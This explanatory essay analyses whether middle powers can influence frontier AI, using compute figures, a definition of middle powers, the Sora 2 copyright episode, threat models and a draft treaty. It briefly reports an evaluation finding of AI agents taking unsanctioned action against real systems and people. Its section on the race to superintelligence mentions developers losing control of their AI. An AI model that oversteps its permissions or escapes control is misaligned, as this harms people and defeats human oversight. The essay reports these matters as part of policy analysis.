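# Can middle powers influence frontier AI development?

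## Who builds frontier AI, and which states are middle powers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small group of companies in the United States and China builds almost all of them. The models and their risks reach most of the world, so governments elsewhere are affected by decisions about design, safety and access that they did not make. Middle powers are states such as the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and the Netherlands, which have significant economic or diplomatic influence but cannot match the United States or China in building frontier AI. Since 2023, middle powers have founded testing institutes, passed AI laws, restricted exports of chip-making machines and hosted international summits, partly in the hope of changing what the leading developers do, though how far they can succeed is disputed.

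### Models, compute and weights

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. It takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Researchers usually measure a training run in arithmetic operations, and a stock of hardware in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

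Laws that regulate frontier AI need a fixed threshold, even though the frontier moves. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

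Developers release models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) on servers it controls and sells access, usually through an interface that other software can call (an API). It can change the terms or end access at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 "notable" models for 2025. API access was the most common form of release, with 45 models, followed by unrestricted open weights.

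### How a frontier model gets made

Building frontier AI starts with the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. American and Japanese companies supply most of the other tools, and Japan also leads in materials. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned chart, puts Japanese firms' share at 55% for silicon wafers and 70% for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, though these figures are rough at best.

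American firms design most AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon chips provide much of the rest. China's Huawei has a small but growing share. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, though its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data quickly enough. The leading makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

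The finished hardware goes into data centres, where the United States is far ahead. For comparing other countries, power capacity is a better guide than the number of data centres. Germany (529) and the UK (523) each have more data centres than China (449), but *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China at over 24 gigawatts by the end of 2026, compared with about 14 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa together and 56 for the United States. These totals include data centres not built for AI. Of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026, three were in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

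Research is spread more widely across countries than the other steps. The United States has the most AI researchers and developers, China leads in publications and citations, and Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI talent per head. Google DeepMind, which does a large part of Google's frontier research, is based in London.

As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, according to a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg. Poleg added up the compute by country, splitting multinational models equally between the countries involved.

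Before release, developers test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and some let outside bodies do the same. The best-known outside tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), belongs to a middle power, the UK. In July 2026, AISI reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people, according to Schwab and colleagues. The developer, in practice an American or Chinese company, then decides whether to release the model. The leading American firms keep their best models closed, while Chinese firms have published several strong open-weight ones.

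So middle powers carry out several of the early steps, along with some of the research and testing. They lack the large-scale compute needed in the middle and the companies that use it to build frontier models.

### Shares of compute, money and models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the newest figures on compute in October 2026. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries combined received roughly 18%, more than China.

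The American share is growing. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), put it at 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies on weaker ones, partly because of American export controls. Smuggling makes China's total less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025, and the median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of its total compute.

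The 18% outside the two leaders is weaker than it looks because it is spread across many countries and American companies presumably own much of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting their chips in all countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) noted in June 2026 that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves the developer Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar share for 2031, with about 5% of the world's compute in Europe and about 11% in all other countries outside the United States and China.

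Spending follows the same pattern. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, estimated American data-centre investment at around $800 billion for the year. Thirteen large Chinese firms planned to spend a combined $139 billion, double their 2025 spending. There is no equally clear figure for the rest of the world. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion, which would leave little for anyone else, but the estimates use different methods, so subtracting one from another is unreliable. Even the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," as quoted in Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026).

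Private investment in AI companies is even more lopsided, though the figures understate investment in China because they exclude state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
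| AI data-centre investment, 2026 | about $800bn | $139bn (13 firms) | no comparable figure | Rhodium Group |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | about $46bn, of which UK $5.9bn | Stanford HAI |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; UK, France, Canada and Hong Kong 1 each | Stanford HAI |

The count of notable models overstates how close the outsiders are to the frontier. Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying list, picks the models by hand and can include one for its high citation rate or historical significance as well as for state-of-the-art performance, so a notable model can be well short of the frontier. South Korea's count of five also depends heavily on one company, LG, whose research arm produced four notable models that year.

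### What makes a state a middle power

Scholars of international relations used the term "middle power" long before anyone applied it to AI, and they never agreed on a definition. Schwab and colleagues list the usual criteria: material and military capability, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and the way a state's diplomats describe it. By the material criteria, a middle power is a state that ranks below the great powers in wealth and arms. By conduct, it is a state that habitually works through coalitions and international bodies, as Canada and Australia have often claimed to do. Neither approach works well for AI. Russia has no frontier developer despite its vast nuclear arsenal, and the Netherlands, with its small army, is home to ASML, which makes equipment for producing advanced chips.

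Writers on AI have therefore made their own definitions. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a February 2026 paper from the London think tank Chatham House, defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops, how people use it and who governs it. The second half of this definition is weak because an aim is easy to announce, and dozens of countries have published national AI strategies.

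Schwab and colleagues, writing in August 2026, define an AI middle power by criteria an outsider can check rather than by ambition. The first is that it hosts no frontier developer. According to published third-party estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. The second is that it has some leverage over how companies deploy models, through its market, regional influence or regulation. Such a state has to govern models made abroad "by companies it cannot license or tax". Schwab and colleagues deliberately drop the usual restriction to advanced economies, so their twenty jurisdictions include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru alongside Japan and Germany.

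This definition is more useful because it identifies what the states have in common, which is that they cannot regulate a model at the point where it is developed. But the numerical threshold has drawbacks. The largest developers increasingly keep the details of their training secret, so applying it means relying on estimates. World compute has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a company well behind the leaders could cross 10^26 in a year or two without bringing its government any closer to matching Washington or Beijing. The better test is whether a state can keep pace with those two, with the threshold as evidence. Economic or diplomatic weight still matters, since a state with neither has little to bargain with.

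### Borderline cases

France and Canada are middle powers, though they have the strongest case for being ranked higher. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release their own general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues found that both companies' estimated compute falls below the frontier threshold. France also plans gigawatt-scale data centres, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that these will at best match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

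The EU is a bloc made up mostly of middle powers, with some smaller states. Schwab and colleagues include it as the twentieth jurisdiction whose laws they map, and Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, lists it among the "middle AI powers". It has no frontier developer either, but its single market is far larger than any member's. If the EU cannot change a developer's behavior by setting conditions on sales, France or the Netherlands alone is very unlikely to.

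Segal's list also includes the Gulf states, which have the largest ambitions of any middle powers. Saudi Arabia wants to be an AI superpower by 2030. The United Arab Emirates ties with the United States at the top of Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's ranking of places to build a data centre, largely because projects there move fast. Cheap energy and sovereign wealth attract foreign developers and their chips, but they are not the same as having a frontier developer at home, so the Gulf states are still middle powers.

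India has nuclear weapons and the population of a great power, but it is a middle power in AI. Private investors put about $4.1 billion into its AI companies in 2025, slightly less than into Canada's. Much of the money for its data centres comes from American firms, and Microsoft alone has pledged $17.5 billion.

Taiwan is harder to classify because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Schwab and colleagues include it as a legal order that makes and enforces its own AI rules. It has no frontier developer, so it counts as a middle power, even though nearly every frontier model depends on TSMC's factories. The classification is based on whether Taiwan can build frontier models, which is separate from what it could gain by withholding supplies.

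The UK is hard to classify because of Google DeepMind. The laboratory was founded in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google, whose parent company is Californian, bought it in 2014. Stanford HAI credits DeepMind's research to Google when it ranks organisations. A strict reader could still object that a frontier developer is based in the UK.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. By their count, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations on Swiss territory account for just one. Vietnam has one position through its firms and four through operations on its soil. A frontier developer's home state is the country where its parent company has its headquarters, and that country's government can give the company orders.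 A host state is a country where the developer keeps researchers, offices or data centres. DeepMind's home state is the United States and its host state is the UK, so the UK counts as a middle power with a frontier laboratory within its jurisdiction. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself, and how much the UK could require of DeepMind under British law is a separate legal question.

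## What counts as influencing frontier development

A middle power influences frontier development when it causes a developer or a superpower to act differently from how it would otherwise have acted. Hosting a frontier laboratory, supplying its machines, buying its models or conducting diplomacy does not count unless it has this effect. Influence cannot be observed directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the middle power.

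The definition includes superpowers because they can give developers orders. A state that persuaded the US government to adopt a new safety requirement would have influenced frontier development without dealing with a company. Influence counts whether it makes development safer or more dangerous, so persuading a developer to release a dangerous model sooner also qualifies.

### Access, self-sufficiency, resilience and a seat at meetings

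Writers on middle powers often treat several aims as one. Chatham House argues that middle powers can secure "durable influence over the global trajectory of AI". But the strategies it offers (specialise, align, share or hedge) would mainly help a state keep some control over the AI it develops and uses at home. A state could achieve that without changing what OpenAI or DeepSeek develops.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes more sharply between the aims of sharing in AI-driven growth, protecting against AI-powered attacks, and gaining strategic leverage. Leicht advises most middle powers not to build frontier models but to strengthen industries that the AI powers will need, such as robotics or chip-making equipment, and to use them as leverage in negotiations. The leverage is mostly for securing a supply of models and chips. Whether it could also lead to safer models or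 a slower AI race is a separate question.

A country can use frontier AI, protect itself from it and attend summits about it without influencing its development. In a hypothetical country, Norland, all civil servants use an American developer's best model. This is access, not influence, because the developer would have sold the model to any paying customer. Norland has also trained a smaller model that could keep its tax office running if the developer cut it off. This self-sufficiency protects Norland from the developer's decisions but doesn't change them. Norland's banks have patched their software so well that attacks by criminals using the newest model fail, but this doesn't change the model's release date or abilities. Norland's minister attends every AI summit, but the companies there promise only what they had already planned to do.

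Norland may be right to spend its money this way, but none of these assets counts as influence yet. Some could help it gain influence later, since a country with its own model can more easily threaten to stop buying someone else's.

### Five things a state might change

| What changes | A change that would count |
|---|---|
| Pace | A developer delays a training run or a release by three months |
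| Capabilities | A developer leaves out training data that would help a model design pathogens |
| Safeguards | A developer adds a filter or an outside test to a model it was going to build anyway |
| Access | A developer opens a model to customers it had planned to exclude, or withdraws it from others |
| Rules | A home state passes a different law, or a developer rewrites its own safety policy |

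A state may affect one of these without affecting the others. When Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there in March 2023, Italians lost access, but that alone did not slow OpenAI's research. A middle power's own laws count as influence under "rules" only if a developer or a superpower acts differently because of them.

### Four tests for a claimed case

Claims of influence need checking because both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Ministers want credit, and companies like to look responsive. Four questions help:

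1. Would the change have happened anyway?
2. Did this state cause it, or did someone else?
3. Did it cost the developer something?
4. Did it last?

Developers often change their products for commercial and technical reasons, and they can present an existing plan as a concession. A plan that predates the pressure, or the same change at a rival that faced no pressure, would suggest that the developer would have made the change anyway.

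Even when outside pressure did change a developer's decision, it may have come from American courts, customers or another government. Timing helps identify the source but is not conclusive, because a developer may act before a formal request if officials have already complained in private or if it expects the request.

A change can count as influence even if the company gives up nothing to make it. But if a company gives up revenue, compute or time, it probably would not have made the change unprompted. Many of the voluntary commitments that companies make at summits are hard to judge because companies give up little to keep them. Influence is worth more the longer the change lasts, so a safeguard that a developer drops after a month still counts as influence but does little good.

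### When a threat works

A polite request can succeed if the developer half agrees with it or wants goodwill. Otherwise the state needs a lever, something it can grant, withhold or make conditional. If it uses the lever as a threat, two conditions have to hold. The developer will give in only if

p × L > C

where p is the chance, in the developer's estimate, that the state carries out the threat, L is the loss the developer would then suffer, and C is the cost of complying. The state, for its part, will carry out the threat only if

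E < B

where E is what doing so would cost the state and B is what it would lose by backing down, mostly credibility in later disputes. The conditions are linked, because a developer that believes E is larger than B will put p close to zero.

Suppose the American developer makes a profit of $300 million a year in Norland. Norland demands that an outside body test each new model before it goes on sale there, and threatens a one-year ban if the developer refuses. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that Norland would impose the ban, so its expected loss from refusing is $120 million. The testing would cost $80 million, so the developer complies. Norland would also carry out the threat, because a ban would cost the country $200 million, while the government puts the damage from backing down at $250 million.

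Suppose the only change is that Norland's hospitals start to rely on the model, which raises the cost of a ban to Norland from $200 million to $400 million. Backing down now costs Norland less than carrying out the ban. Once the developer realizes this, it lowers its estimate of p, and if that estimate falls below about 27% (80 divided by 300), it does better to refuse. The developer would still lose just as much from a ban, but Norland's reliance on the model has weakened its threat.

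Real threats are harder to make work than this one, for two reasons. First, complying has to protect the developer. If the developer thinks there is a 15% chance that Norland will ban it even after it complies, complying lowers the risk by only 25 percentage points, which is worth $75 million and no longer covers the cost of testing. Second, the developer may also have to weigh the precedent, since other governments could ask for the same thing.

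The size of the demand matters most. If Norland asked for a three-month delay to a worldwide release, and the delay cost the developer $2 billion, the developer would do better to refuse, even if a ban were certain. So a middle power acting alone has a much better chance of changing safeguards than the pace of development, at least by threatening to close its market.

### Japan's request over Sora 2

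In October 2025, Japan asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from copying Japanese characters, and OpenAI did tighten its policy. Sora 2 is not a general-purpose model, so even a clear success for Japan would have changed only a frontier developer's product, not frontier AI itself. The episode is still a good case for the tests because the sequence of events is fairly clear and a Japanese lawmaker claimed credit.

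OpenAI released the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Copyright owners who did not want their characters in users' videos had to opt out. Newcomer's *Hollywood Sees OpenAI Turning its Back on the Movies* reports that OpenAI had announced this policy to the studios only the week before. On 3 October (4 October in Japan), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed course in a blog post, *Sora update #1*. He wrote that rightsholders would soon get control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with them.

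Japan's Cabinet Office made its request on 6 October, and the minister for intellectual property strategy, Minoru Kiuchi, made it public on 10 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). OpenAI's announcement came before the formal request, so the request cannot have caused the announcement unless OpenAI expected it.

The same dates are evidence against a popular American explanation, that OpenAI changed its policy in response to the Motion Picture Association. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* presented the change this way, citing the association's criticism of OpenAI on that same Monday. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) also dates Altman's switch to three days after the launch, before the association's criticism.

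Informal pressure may have come earlier. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker from Japan's ruling party, heard about the problem on 1 October and protested directly to Altman and other executives, according to Bishop, who runs a small gaming site. If so, Shiozaki reached OpenAI before it changed course, though the site is a weak source for such an important detail.

According to Comics Beat, Shiozaki wrote that Japan's "strong concerns" were clearly the basis for the change. He had found that Sora 2 produced popular anime characters but not Mickey Mouse or Superman. Yet the filters had let plenty of other American characters through. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) described days of "Nazi SpongeBob" and videos of Rick and Morty. Altman's post supports Shiozaki's claim better, because it praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" and singled out no other country. OpenAI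 evidently knew that Japanese works mattered to Sora's users, but we can't tell from this whose complaint was decisive.

Hollywood is more likely to have caused the change. Film studios had recently sued other companies that make image and video generators, so OpenAI had good reason to fear them. Newcomer notes that Altman's post appeared a few hours after Newcomer's own story "caused a bit of a stir". According to Field, Altman attributed the change only to conversations with "stakeholders". MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) reports that when OpenAI announced further Sora policies later that month, it said they were a response to studios, unions and talent agencies.

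The formal request could still have affected what OpenAI did next. Japan's digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said the government had asked for an opt-in system, payment for rightsholders and a way to have videos deleted, and that OpenAI had complied on deletion (The Japan Times, 2025). Altman had already promised versions of the opt-in system and payment on 3 October, so the request's main possible effect was on deletion. But American copyright law already encourages platforms to remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

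Japan had little to threaten OpenAI with. Shiozaki suggested using the investigative powers in the country's new AI Promotion Act, but the Act has no direct penalties (The Express Tribune, *Japanese government urges OpenAI to prevent copyright violations in Sora 2*, 2025). In the inequality, L was small and probably consisted mostly of bad publicity. C was small too, because OpenAI was building filters for Hollywood anyway. Even a weak threat might have been enough to get anime characters added to them.

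The change had drawbacks for OpenAI. Eight days after launch, the app was refusing even public-domain characters such as Steamboat Willie, and users were furious, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026, though the novelty may simply have worn off. Asking for permission also had commercial advantages. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed before any money was paid.

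It is less clear whether the change lasted. On 27 October CODA, a trade association for Japanese rightsholders, was still treating Sora 2 as an opt-out service and demanded in a letter that OpenAI stop training on CODA members' works without permission (*OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出*, 2025). Four days later, Japan's content industry complained in a joint statement that Altman had only hinted at opt-in and that nobody had confirmed it as company policy. In November OpenAI said its guardrails did block well-known characters unless the owners consented, according to Fortune (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora, citing a need for focus and growing demand for compute, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*. Altman had promised to apply the approach across OpenAI's other products, so those products would be a better place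 to look for a lasting effect.

Whoever caused the change, it affected safeguards, not capabilities. According to the official minutes of a Cabinet Office panel on 24 October, one member said that OpenAI had made protected characters harder to generate but that the model could clearly still reproduce them.

### Replaying events without the country

Another way to check a claim of influence is to ask what would have happened without the country. Without Japan, Sora's users would have had no Pikachu to misuse, but they would still have put SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform, the studios would still have objected, and Altman would very likely have backed down the same week.

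However, imagining history without a whole country removes too much. Without the Netherlands there would be no ASML, and every frontier developer would suffer. That would show how much they depend on Dutch machines, but not whether the Dutch government had ever changed what they do. A fairer test keeps the country's companies, customers and culture and removes only what its government and politicians did. In Japan's case, OpenAI would probably still have made its 3 October announcement. The deletion procedure and the speed at which OpenAI extended its filters to anime are most likely to have been different.

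The method fails when two pressures would each have been enough. If Japan's complaints and Hollywood's were each sufficient to end the opt-out policy, removing either one leaves the outcome the same, so neither seems to have had any influence. Yet removing both would have left the policy in place. It is therefore sensible to remove them together and credit the group. The same applies to middle powers acting in a coalition, since the coalition may change a developer's behaviour even when no single member was necessary.

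## The argument that frontier AI is a two-player contest

Many analysts think middle powers cannot influence frontier AI, whether they act alone or together. In their view the contest has two players, the United States and China, and everyone else can only prepare for the outcome. The reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Two countries do nearly all frontier AI development.
2. Developers and their home states decide what gets built.
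3. Outsiders cannot impose costs on them larger than the value of staying ahead.
4. Where outsiders could impose such costs, fear of retaliation stops them.
5. Outsiders cannot act together for long.

So middle powers are rule-takers: they must live with terms that others set and have no part in setting them.

The strong form of the conclusion is that middle powers cannot change anything about frontier AI, including its safeguards and who gets access to it. The weak form is only that they cannot change how fast it develops.

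### Who builds frontier AI, and who decides

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, and Segal gives a reason to expect the gap to grow. Developers may keep needing vast amounts of energy, compute and money, and AI may speed up its own development. In a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Leicht estimated that a coalition of American allies would need about $500 billion over four years, and roughly 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, to build a competitive model. Leicht thinks that the allies could afford this but probably won't try, and that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

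Premise 1 would be false if a model from another country matched the best American or Chinese ones. South Korea gained four more entries on Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) judges that Korean models are still not on par with the leaders.

Outsiders can still have influence over a concentrated industry. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large airliners, but they design them around engines from other companies, including Britain's Rolls-Royce. Premise 1 identifies who would have to behave differently, but it doesn't settle whether anyone else can make them do so.

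Premise 2 fits the way Washington behaves. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (July 2026) reported that the Trump administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, and described models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence. But customers, suppliers and regulators can change what a developer decides, even when the developer has the final say.

Developers and their home states also want different things, which gives outsiders a chance to gain influence. Leicht suggests that a middle power build data centres for an American developer in return for a contract guaranteeing it the same commercial models as the American market. If Washington later restricted exports, the developer would risk losing the data centres, so it would have a reason to lobby for an exemption. Leicht says no deal yet includes such a guarantee. Evidence that a developer had changed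 a decision at a foreign government's request would count against premise 2 more than any proposal.

### Costs and retaliation

A threat works only if p × L > C, where C is what the developer would lose by complying. Premise 3 is most convincing when complying means giving up the lead. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field) could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", with itself at the top. A government that believes this would accept very large losses to stay ahead.

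However, C is that large only if the demand is. Accepting an outside test or a new filter is a far smaller loss for the developer than losing its lead. Some outsiders can also threaten the lead, because they supply the machines and memory that developers need to keep growing. Settling premise 3 requires knowing how many months a supply cut would delay the leader and how long it would take to find replacements.

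Retaliation adds another term to the threatening state's calculation. The state will carry out its threat only if

E + R < B

where E is the direct cost of doing so, R is the expected cost of retaliation and B is the cost of backing down. In the earlier example, backing down would cost Norland $50 million more than carrying out its ban. If it expects American tariffs to cost more than that, it does better to back down.

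The United States has many ways to raise R. Brookings lists licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security relationships. Leicht adds intelligence sharing, support for Ukraine and access to the AI coding agents that any rival project would need. Disputes can also spread to other subjects, as when, according to Leicht, the American side brought food safety standards into talks on a UK–US technology deal in December 2025. Lawfare, which covers national security law, notes that China has also used restrictions on mineral exports to put pressure on other countries.

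But retaliation has drawbacks for the superpower too. American chip-making relies on European, Japanese and South Korean equipment, materials and memory, which Brookings considers a reason for restraint on all sides. In a 2025 essay, *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht granted middle powers "(some) agency" because a superpower's strategy might suffer if it drove partners to its rival.

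Premise 4 is hard to test because a government that fears retaliation may never make its demand. Few recorded reprisals could therefore mean either that the danger is small or that fear usually deters governments from making demands. Cases in which a state went ahead despite an explicit threat, and evidence of plans that officials dropped, would be more informative.

### Whether a coalition can hold

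Suppose five countries negotiate a joint deal with a superpower that is worth $10 billion to each of them and collapses if any of them leaves. The superpower then offers $15 billion to the first country to leave. Each country gains by accepting and knows that the others have the same offer. If one accepts, the joint deal collapses and the superpower pays $15 billion instead of $50 billion.

Leicht expects real coalitions to have this problem. The UK, Japan and South Korea are still fairly content with their relationships with Washington, so they have little reason to risk them for a European-led project. Europe is also divided. France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, though the EU signed in June 2026. Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that warns Pax Silica's members against "duplicative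 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send the letter.

Members can make leaving less attractive. Leicht would have every country pay its whole share on the first day, with no refunds. Brookings would tie access to shared compute and contracts to continued contributions, and would decide major allocations by supermajority so that no single member could block them. According to guywj's summary in *The Future's Not Set*, the investor Judith Dada's proposal in the *Economist* would pool Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and other assets, each a fragile bargaining chip on its own.

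Past projects support both sides. Airbus succeeded with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivery and binding launch orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and no single party had to deliver a product. Neither project was meant to put pressure on a superpower, so a coalition whose members turned down attractive offers to leave would be better evidence against premise 5.

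How long a coalition must last also depends on its aim. It might have to hold for decades to stop a training race, but it may need to hold only until developers have set up a process for outside testing if its aim is to get them to accept such testing, because continuing then takes little extra effort.

### Why outside pressure might backfire

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht makes the political case against outside pressure. The essay addresses AI safety advocates who lobby other governments in the hope of changing AI development in the United States and China. Leicht argues that rules imposed from abroad work best when few politicians notice them. Mid-level officials negotiate the details, companies build systems to comply, and by the time opposition forms, the rules are hard to remove. Leicht cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as perhaps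 the one successful example.

AI gets more attention than it used to, and so does foreign regulation of American technology companies. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can now ask Washington to fight it. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would encourage Europe to keep regulating American AI companies.

The essay also argues that such pressure does harm. American safety advocates have to answer accusations that they are importing European governance. Announcing that a treaty is meant to constrain the United States makes it harder to get one that does. Middle-power governments also lose trust in advocates who ask them to use scarce leverage for the benefit of the whole world. Leicht would rather the advocates help these countries withstand misuse and economic disruption. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Ball similarly argue that middle powers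 can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Publicity could have the opposite effect, however, if American voters also want stricter rules, because their legislators could use a foreign law as a model. Leicht's claim would be easier to assess with a comparison of how developers responded to similar foreign rules before and after AI became a prominent political issue.

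Leicht does not consistently hold the strong form of the conclusion. The essay calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice "a very effective implementation tool" for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but questions how much the code adds to California's law. Leicht also concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but calls using it to halt AI development "economically suicidal". In the later interview, Leicht suggested using the same leverage to secure chips for an allied project. This demand is more realistic because the United States could agree to it and keep both its supplies and its lead.

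### The Vassal's Wager

The bleakest version of the two-player argument comes from a theoretical model in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025). The paper assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development, and it focuses on rapid progress, in which AI takes over the main bottlenecks of AI research. Whoever has the best AI then improves it fastest, so the lead keeps growing. The paper also assumes that this lead translates into overwhelming military power.

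Under these assumptions, the superpowers race to superintelligence, with three possible outcomes. One superpower gains permanent dominance, a superpower falling behind attacks while it can still stop its rival, or the developers lose control of their AI, which could cause human extinction.

A middle power can then ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy Amadori and colleagues call the Vassal's Wager. For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the wager can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each condition is likely to be met.

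The forecast assumes, rather than shows, that there is no agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a superpower's own interest. If so, a middle power might affect the outcome by changing what the superpowers believe about the risks, without having to force either to stop.

The result depends even more on automated research. Without it, the lead need not keep growing or become a decisive military advantage. Amadori and colleagues say they cannot forecast this case in detail, but they expect middle powers to still lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) considers four scenarios instead of relying on one.

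The race itself does not explain why middle powers cannot stop it, so Amadori and colleagues argue this separately. They accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding supplies, but expect the superpowers to develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". This fits poorly with the rest of their model, because if a small lead keeps compounding, a delay of even one year could decide who wins. Cutting off supplies would have less effect than that suggests, however, since chips already in data centres would keep running and a cut aimed at one superpower would help the other.

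Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to use their weapons if a superpower crossed a red line in AI development. Amadori and colleagues find such a threat unconvincing, because the red line would be unclear and the threat would leave no room for smaller steps. In the inequality, L is enormous but p is close to zero.

The United Arab Emirates may be a counterexample to the idea that dependence makes a country a vassal. Chatham House says the UAE aligned with the United States "from a position of strength" by becoming the first international partner in the Stargate data-centre project. Leicht thinks the UAE could not ask for much, since it struggled even to get permission to import the chips. Even if the UAE did get a good bargain, that is weak evidence of how a superpower with superintelligence would treat its allies.

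### A treaty with two vetoes

Some opponents of the AI race would also put its two leaders, the United States and China, in charge of ending it. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The two countries would be the initial members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other countries to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they could not vote.

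The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A French company could therefore need permission from the US and China to train a fairly small model, while France would have no say over American or Chinese training runs.

Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who matters most to any agreement, and argue that having fewer decision-makers would make the treaty easier to adapt. They leave the council's final membership to negotiation and think it may eventually include states with "specific leverage over AI development".

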